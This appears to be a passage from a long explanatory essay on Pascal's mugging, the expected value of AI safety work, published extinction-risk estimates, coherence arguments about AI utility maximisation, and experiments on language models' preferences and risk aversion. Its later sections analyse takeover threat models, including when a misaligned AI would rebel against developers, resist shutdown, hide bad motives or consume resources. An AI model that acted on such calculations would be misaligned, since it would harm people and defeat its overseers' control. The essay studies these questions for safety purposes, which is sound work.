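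Each individual's chance of changing the outcome is small because so many people share the work. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that this is unavoidable in any large project that either succeeds or fails, and that the comparison with Pascal's wager is fair only if the whole project has a tiny chance of success. The mugger's scheme fits that description, because he would still almost certainly be lying if 10,000 people paid him five dollars each.

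An average share can mislead, however, because the next recruit may add much less than one in a million if the best projects already have enough staff. The field's net effect is also uncertain. If its work has a 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2% chance of causing one, the risk falls by one percentage point, but if the figures are reversed, it rises by one. Matthews counts it as a success that Chris Olah, whom he met at the 2015 conference, went on to co-found Anthropic. Someone who thinks another leading AI company intensified the race would count it as a harm.

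### Voting and seat belts

Kokotajlo (2018) argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to reject this kind of work for its low chance of success without also rejecting ordinary behaviour, such as voting and wearing a seat belt. The United States has about 10 road deaths per billion miles driven, and not wearing a seat belt roughly doubles the risk. Wearing one on a 100-mile drive therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of saving the driver's life.

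A commenter objected that the average American drives 10,000 miles a year, which raises the chance to one in 10,000 per year. The chances add up over a lifetime of journeys, but no one can have enough careers to make a one-in-a-million success likely.

Voting is a closer match. Kokotajlo relies on a study by Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), which put the average chance that one vote would decide a US presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. Someone who votes in 15 such elections will almost certainly never decide one, and most of the benefit from a better president goes to other people. Many people vote out of civic duty, but those who vote to influence the result don't seem to be making the same mistake as the mugger's victim.

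The 1 in 60 million figure comes from polls and past results, but nobody has comparable data on AI safety careers. The comparison shows that a one-in-a-million chance isn't too small to act on, but not that an AI safety career offers that chance. Kokotajlo accepts that the chance may be far lower. In that case, he argues, critics should accuse people in the field of overconfidence, as they would a friend who buys a lottery ticket after miscalculating the odds. He thinks it naive to call these people victims of Pascal's mugging, and equally naive to insist that preventing extinction would take priority even at a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success.

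### Leaving out future generations

Most of the huge numbers disappear if we count only people alive today. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He writes that if they could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is 0.001 times the 8.2 billion people alive today.

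The 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of its size would save 820,000 lives on average, which is still a lot. Gowers doesn't claim that mathematicians can achieve either reduction. He joined the panel because he didn't know how worried to be, and he thought the stakes were high enough to justify finding out.

Suppose a person is choosing between a medical career that is certain to save 500 lives and an AI safety career with a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone alive. The AI safety career saves 8,200 lives on average, so it is the better choice, and it remains better as long as the chance is above about 1 in 16 million. This argument assumes only that saving more lives is proportionally better, which Harsanyi's theorem supports for a fixed population. It doesn't require total utilitarianism or any view about the value of creating people.

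Future people strengthen the case even if each counts for much less than someone alive today. If each of the next 12 generations is as large as the present one and each person in it counts for a tenth as much, together they count for 1.2 times as much as everyone now living.

### With a limit on utility or a probability threshold

The bounded utility function from earlier, 1 − e^(−n/K) with K at 10 billion, gives a similar answer when only living people count, but a very different one when Bostrom's future lives count too. The table shows the probability of preventing extinction above which an AI safety career is better than saving 500 people for certain.

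| Lives at stake | Linear utility | Bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 11 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 20 trillion | 1 in 20 million |
| 10⁵² | 1 in 2 × 10⁴⁹ | 1 in 20 million |

Counting more future lives makes ever smaller chances of preventing extinction worth taking if utility is linear in the number of lives, but it less than doubles the value of preventing extinction if utility is bounded. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction should choose AI safety under either function, but Bostrom's example of reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worthless to an agent with bounded utility.

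A small enough limit K would change the decision. If K is one million, saving 500 people for certain is better than any chance below about 1 in 2,000 of saving everyone. But Kokotajlo points out that a limit this strict would also undermine the case for other attempts to help very large groups, including voting in national elections.

Advice based on probability thresholds is less consistent. Under Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, a career with a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference still counts. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 excludes that career but not the field's 1% chance of success, so a government should fund the field even though each researcher should do something else. Kosonen's asteroid defence operators faced the same problem, so it counts against the threshold more than against the research.

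### Published estimates of the risk

All these calculations depend on the risk being more than negligible, and most published estimates are far above that level. Researchers still rely on a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

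Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their median answer was 10%. The models' answers varied much less than the researchers' did, but they probably reflect the published estimates in their training data, so they are not independent evidence.

In another question from the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this result along with estimates of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy.

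These figures don't all measure the same thing. Amodei's covers anything that goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, while others cover extinction alone. The estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject, surveyed before the talk began.

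Recent statements have been no more reassuring. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned over similar concerns, a senior colleague put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Christiano, whose proof against unbounded utilities appeared earlier, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). In a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026).

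### Whether such numbers mean anything

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls these estimates "a hunch with a percent sign". The chance of dying in a plane crash is calculated from a century of records, but AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no such records for it. Combining many estimates doesn't help if none of them has a basis. In a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%, and the highest group median was 4.75%. Shendruk also notes that the organisers of the 2023 survey warned that AI researchers do not forecast accurately on many of the survey's questions.

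*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that experts tend to overestimate risks from their own field and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. The post also mentions that the base rate for human extinction is zero, but nobody could have observed any other rate, because extinction would have left no one to observe it.

A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, another forum post, proposed a better base rate. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any decade, and the commenter put the human risk over the next ten years at about 1 in 10 million. If that is right, eliminating the risk would save an average of only 820 people alive today. The entire field would then achieve little more than our one doctor, and the case for it would again depend on future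 generations. But no other mammal has built machines that might outthink it, so their extinction rate is a poor guide to the risk from AI.

The sceptics are right that nobody can measure these probabilities, but an unknown risk isn't necessarily small. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to the commenter's estimate and 10% to the view that the risk is 10%. Their overall estimate is about 1%, and most of that comes from the higher figure. The mugger's promise dominates Pascal's calculation in a similar way, but a mugger can always promise more lives, whereas a probability can't exceed 100%. A theory given one-in-a-billion credence therefore adds at most one in a billion to the estimate.

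In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell asks whether people who dismiss AI risk are confident that it is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable. He argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we develop technology we can't be confident humanity would survive.

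Chappell's modest conclusion leaves open how much to spend and whether a given person should work on AI instead of malaria. The sceptics' objection is much stronger against claims that answer those questions. If an AI safety career has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, it saves 82,000 living people on average. If the chance is one in a billion, it saves about eight, far fewer than the doctor's 500. Nobody has the evidence to tell these two probabilities apart, so Matthews's complaint about made-up numbers still applies, even when the calculation leaves out the 10⁵² future people. Averaging the two probabilities would favour AI safety, but only because of the more optimistic guess, and Karnofsky's adjustment would shrink that kind of estimate the most.

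## What the criticism means for AI systems themselves

The absurd results of unbounded expected utility are a danger from AI only if capable AI systems will in fact maximise expected utility.

### The coherence argument

Many writers on AI safety have used what they call the coherence argument to predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. They claim that certain theorems prove that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a plan that is worse, by its own standards, than another available plan. Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles between three cities, makes this mistake. A sufficiently advanced AI, they argue, would avoid such losses, so it must behave like an expected utility maximiser. They usually add that it would then seek power and resist being shut down.

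The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite proves this. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's mentions losses. Dutch book theorems show that some agents with faulty probabilities can be led into a guaranteed loss, but these theorems place no conditions on what an agent wants. The complete class theorem covers both choices and losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a LessWrong post written in response, states the missing claim precisely and proves that it is false in general.

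Money pumps make a better case. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes one for each axiom in a 2022 book. But his pumps against agents who violate transitivity, independence or continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so Thornley focuses on completeness.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it may still have no preference between the two. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

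Suppose the agent owns the egg and the dollar, and a trader offers the album in exchange. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album. If the agent accepts again, it has lost a dollar for nothing. But its preferences do not force it to make either trade, and it can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has made the first trade keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up.

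Thornley shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the policy makes it choose C over B because B is worse than A. If the agent preferred B to C, C would also be worse than A. Both remaining options would then be worse than A, and an agent that knew they were coming would have taken A.

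The policy gradually changes how the agent behaves. Before the trades, it might have picked the egg over the album, but now it won't. After many such choices, it may be hard to tell apart from an agent with complete preferences. Even so, Thornley's example shows that an advanced AI could have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable. The gaps might be useful, since an AI with no preference about whether someone presses its off switch would have less reason to interfere.

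An agent with complete preferences cannot use this defence. The woman who ignored small probabilities and paid $100 to stop a raffle organiser from making her an offer had complete preferences, so she needs some other way to stick to a plan.

### What counts as an outcome

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility can depend on the agent's whole history. We can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. A robot that only twitches is then a perfect expected utility maximiser. Omohundro's traveller is one too, if it values being in a different city each day.

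On this reading, the prediction that AI will maximise expected utility doesn't rule anything out. It becomes useful only if we also assume that the AI's utility depends on the state of the world, such as the number of paperclips, and not on how the AI brings that state about. Yudkowsky's examples make this assumption. His hospital administrator, for instance, cares only about the number of lives saved. But the assumption is an intuition about what AI systems will care about, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

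Preferences about actions can also be coherent. A LessWrong critic of the coherence argument describes a trading program based on another program whose only goal is profit. When the profit-seeker would make a legal trade, the new program gets a utility of 1 for copying it. When the profit-seeker would break the law, the new program gets a utility of 1 for making no trade. Anything else has a utility of 0. The new program satisfies all the axioms and makes every legal trade the profit-seeker would make, but it won't take an action it identifies as illegal, however profitable. Similarly, a chess program that considers only legal moves can beat every human player without ever trying to hack into an opponent's computer.

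### Pressure without a theorem

Someone who expects AI to be dangerous can accept all this and base the argument on how people build AI systems instead. Developers reward results, and results are often easier to check than conduct. A trading firm knows every evening how much its program has earned, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Training may therefore favour systems that treat rules as obstacles. Money, computing power and freedom from interference also help with almost any difficult goal, so a system that pursues such goals well has a reason to seek them, whether or not its preferences are complete.

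This is a better argument than the one from theorems, but it makes the danger depend on costs and incentives. The LessWrong critic suggests that a developer could train a profit-seeker, then train a second program to imitate it except when the profit-seeker breaks a rule. This would roughly double the cost. Companies that want their customers' trust might pay that, but they would be less likely to in a race to build the most powerful system. The method also fails if the profit-seeker is dangerous before anyone can copy it, and people may be unable to tell whether a much more capable system is following the rules.

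Pressure for results also doesn't produce the recklessness that critics of unbounded utility describe. A trading program that paid every mugger would earn less than one that ignored them, so training would discourage paying. But ordinary training includes no choices with astronomical payoffs, so it can't distinguish a system with unbounded utility from one whose utility levels off at a trillion dollars. How a system would behave at higher stakes depends on how it generalizes from training.

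### How consistent language models are

Researchers have tested parts of the prediction on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred. They varied the order of the options and used the answers to estimate each model's utility for each outcome. More capable models were more consistent. In the largest models, three randomly chosen outcomes had a less than 1% chance of forming a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

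The study also included gambles, and the average gap between a gamble's estimated utility and the expected utility of its outcomes shrank as models became more capable. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

These results support the prediction to some extent, but the models were not utilitarians. GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Utility also often rose with the logarithm of the quantity, whereas for someone who maximises expected total welfare it would rise in proportion to the quantity. A model whose utility followed this curve at every quantity would still be reckless about large enough payoffs, but a curve fitted to a limited range is very weak evidence of how the model would value 10¹⁰⁰ lives.

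In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

Other experiments raise doubts about how stable such preferences are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order as when they were asked the question alone. But the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model's exchange rate for human lives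 depends on whether it is writing an essay or a video script, it does not have a single utility function over lives.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models gave consistent answers to questions like Mazeika's, and the utilities estimated from those answers predicted 94.4% of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

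The models could do better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the researchers just told them to make their best effort. One reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, suspected that the models knew the competition was fake. The researchers replied that the models did worse work when the funding offered in the same kind of prompt was for something harmful, such as bioweapons research, so they were not ignoring the outcomes. This is a good reply, but more capable models might behave differently, and so might the same models in tasks other than writing.

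*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, 2025) tested eight models on trade-offs involving outcomes such as shutdown, deletion and loss of computing power. Only five of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off type showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Omohundro predicted that machines would act to achieve their goals. A model's consistent ranking of outcomes is only weak evidence for that prediction if the ranking doesn't affect how hard the model works or what it gives up.

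### Risk and long shots

Language models are usually cautious with ordinary amounts of money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. All of them were risk-averse, though to different degrees, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive. But reordering the options, or adding a third that was clearly worse than one of the original two, could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two over the other.

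Some of this caution probably comes from training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that such training makes them more risk-averse. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested whether models would accept contracts for tasks they might fail, and found that every model was risk-averse. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success.

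The St Petersburg gamble is a more direct test of how models treat unlimited payoffs. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play. In one version of the test, 26 gave a finite amount, and the median was $10. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 of the models bid in line with its expected value of $21. At least a dozen models must therefore have bid more for the limited game than for the unlimited one, although the unlimited game pays at least as much however the coin lands. The low bids for the original game don't show that these models have bounded utility, because the models may have learned from their training data that people offer small sums for it.

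A model's caution can also disappear at higher stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a choice between a modest payment and a less likely prize of astronomical size. Without special training, it chose the modest payment only about 2% of the time.

### Whether a bound makes an AI safe

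A bounded utility function would prevent an AI from pursuing ever larger payoffs at ever smaller odds. But in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that such an AI could still use up every resource within its reach. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. Its utility could be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so no outcome is worth more than 1.

Suppose the AI has made a million paperclips but thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it has miscounted or that its sensors are faulty. Its expected utility is 0.999999999. If it makes another million, or builds better sensors and counts again, it might cut that chance to one in a trillion. The gain is less than a billionth, but the AI has no other use for the steel and electricity, so it carries on. A sensible agent never becomes completely certain, so there is always some doubt left to reduce. If the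 AI were asked for exactly a million paperclips, it would stop making extra ones but would still keep counting them forever.

Bounding an agent's utility limits how much large payoffs count without limiting what the agent does to get them. The agent with bounded utility refused to pay Pascal's mugger because it had a better use for its five dollars, whereas the paperclip AI has no other use for its resources.

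Designers could give the AI a reason to stop by subtracting a millionth from its utility for every tonne of steel it uses. Removing all its remaining doubt would add only a billionth to its expected utility, so it would not use another tonne. But the designers would have to penalize every side effect that matters. If they forgot electricity use, the AI might take all the electricity to run more checks.

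They could instead tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Bostrom objects that this doesn't rule out extreme plans. Covering the Earth with factories also has a better than 95% chance of producing a million paperclips, and if the AI thought of that plan first, the rule would allow it. His argument is convincing for an AI that cares only about the final number of paperclips, but much less so for one that also cares about how it acts, like the trading program that refuses to break the law.

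### Paying AI systems that avoid risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes using a bound to make rebellion less attractive. It considers a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The AI thinks that rebelling would give it a 50% chance of seizing the universe's resources and otherwise leave it with nothing. Its developers offer to pay it for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their word.

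If the AI's utility is proportional to its resources, the developers would have to offer it about 98% of the universe, since 0.51 × 0.98 is roughly 0.5. Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AI systems towards a utility function like this one, where w is wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

With this function, even the whole universe has a utility of no more than 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5. An offer of $394 has a utility of about 0.981, and 0.51 × 0.981 is slightly more than 0.5, so the AI cooperates. Spread over time, this is a wage of about 10 cents a day. Because the function is exponential, the AI's existing wealth doesn't affect its choice.

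The number 0.01 sets how cautious the AI is. A higher number makes it more cautious, but too much caution can lead it to steal small sums. Suppose the AI could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At 0.01, stealing would have an expected utility of about 0.09, so the AI would still prefer to cooperate. At 0.1, stealing would have an expected utility of about 0.63 and cooperating only 0.51, so it would steal. With a much smaller number, such as 0.000001, the AI would be almost indifferent to risk when $1,000 is at stake, but an offer of about $3.94 million would still be enough to prevent a rebellion.

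The proposal fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. If it thinks a rebellion has a 99% chance of success and the developers have a 98% chance of keeping their word, no payment can be worth more than 0.98, so it rebels. As in Bostrom's example, once every prize is close to the utility limit, tiny differences in probability decide what the AI does. Forethought accepts that this will be a problem with extremely powerful systems, but expects weaker ones to come first. Developers could pay these weaker systems to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe.

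Threats may be another problem, because this function, like the earlier one for lives saved, has no lower limit. Developers would have to add a limit, with the drawbacks already described, or make sure the AI could never owe anyone money.

A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* worried that developers would not want to use a model that had admitted to having the wrong goals, and would keep retraining it until it stopped accepting deals. This might produce models with worse motives that hide them better. Another reader asked whether the plan would remove useful warnings, because an AI would rebel only once it was sure to win. Forethought published a reply arguing that an AI that gave convincing evidence of its own misalignment in return for payment would serve as a warning without doing any damage. The first commenter doubted that people would take such evidence as seriously as a failed takeover.

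A further objection, in the comments on *Risk-Averse AIs*, is that anyone who knew how to give a superintelligent AI an attitude to risk could give it good goals instead. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is easier to instill. Many different levels of caution would be enough, and a trainer can calculate which choice in a gamble to reward. Judging whether an AI has good values is much harder.

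### Training models to avoid risk

Developers can't safely train an AI by giving it real opportunities to take over the world, and a capable AI might recognise fake ones. They would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to enormous ones. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does. According to their summary of the study, the training gambles had prizes of at most $100. After learning from worked examples, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 70% of gambles with astronomical stakes, up from 2%. Two other training methods raised the figure to 52% and 39%. The increase is impressive, but an AI that rebelled in 30% of such cases would not be safe, and the researchers say that the method is not yet reliable.

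In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make caution part of a model's character. They wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse agent and trained four models to behave as though it were always in their prompt. The description used the same utility function as Forethought's example, so a model should choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5.

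The researchers then changed the form of the questions, for instance by replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely" or by requiring the model to act through a software tool. The two Qwen models with character training made the right choice in 90% and 95% of these cases on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained on worked examples or similar data. With the two Gemma models, the older methods did at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down favourable bets in every question designed to test for this. In all four models, the training increased the preference for immediate rewards over later ones, which is a drawback for a plan that relies on promises of future payment.
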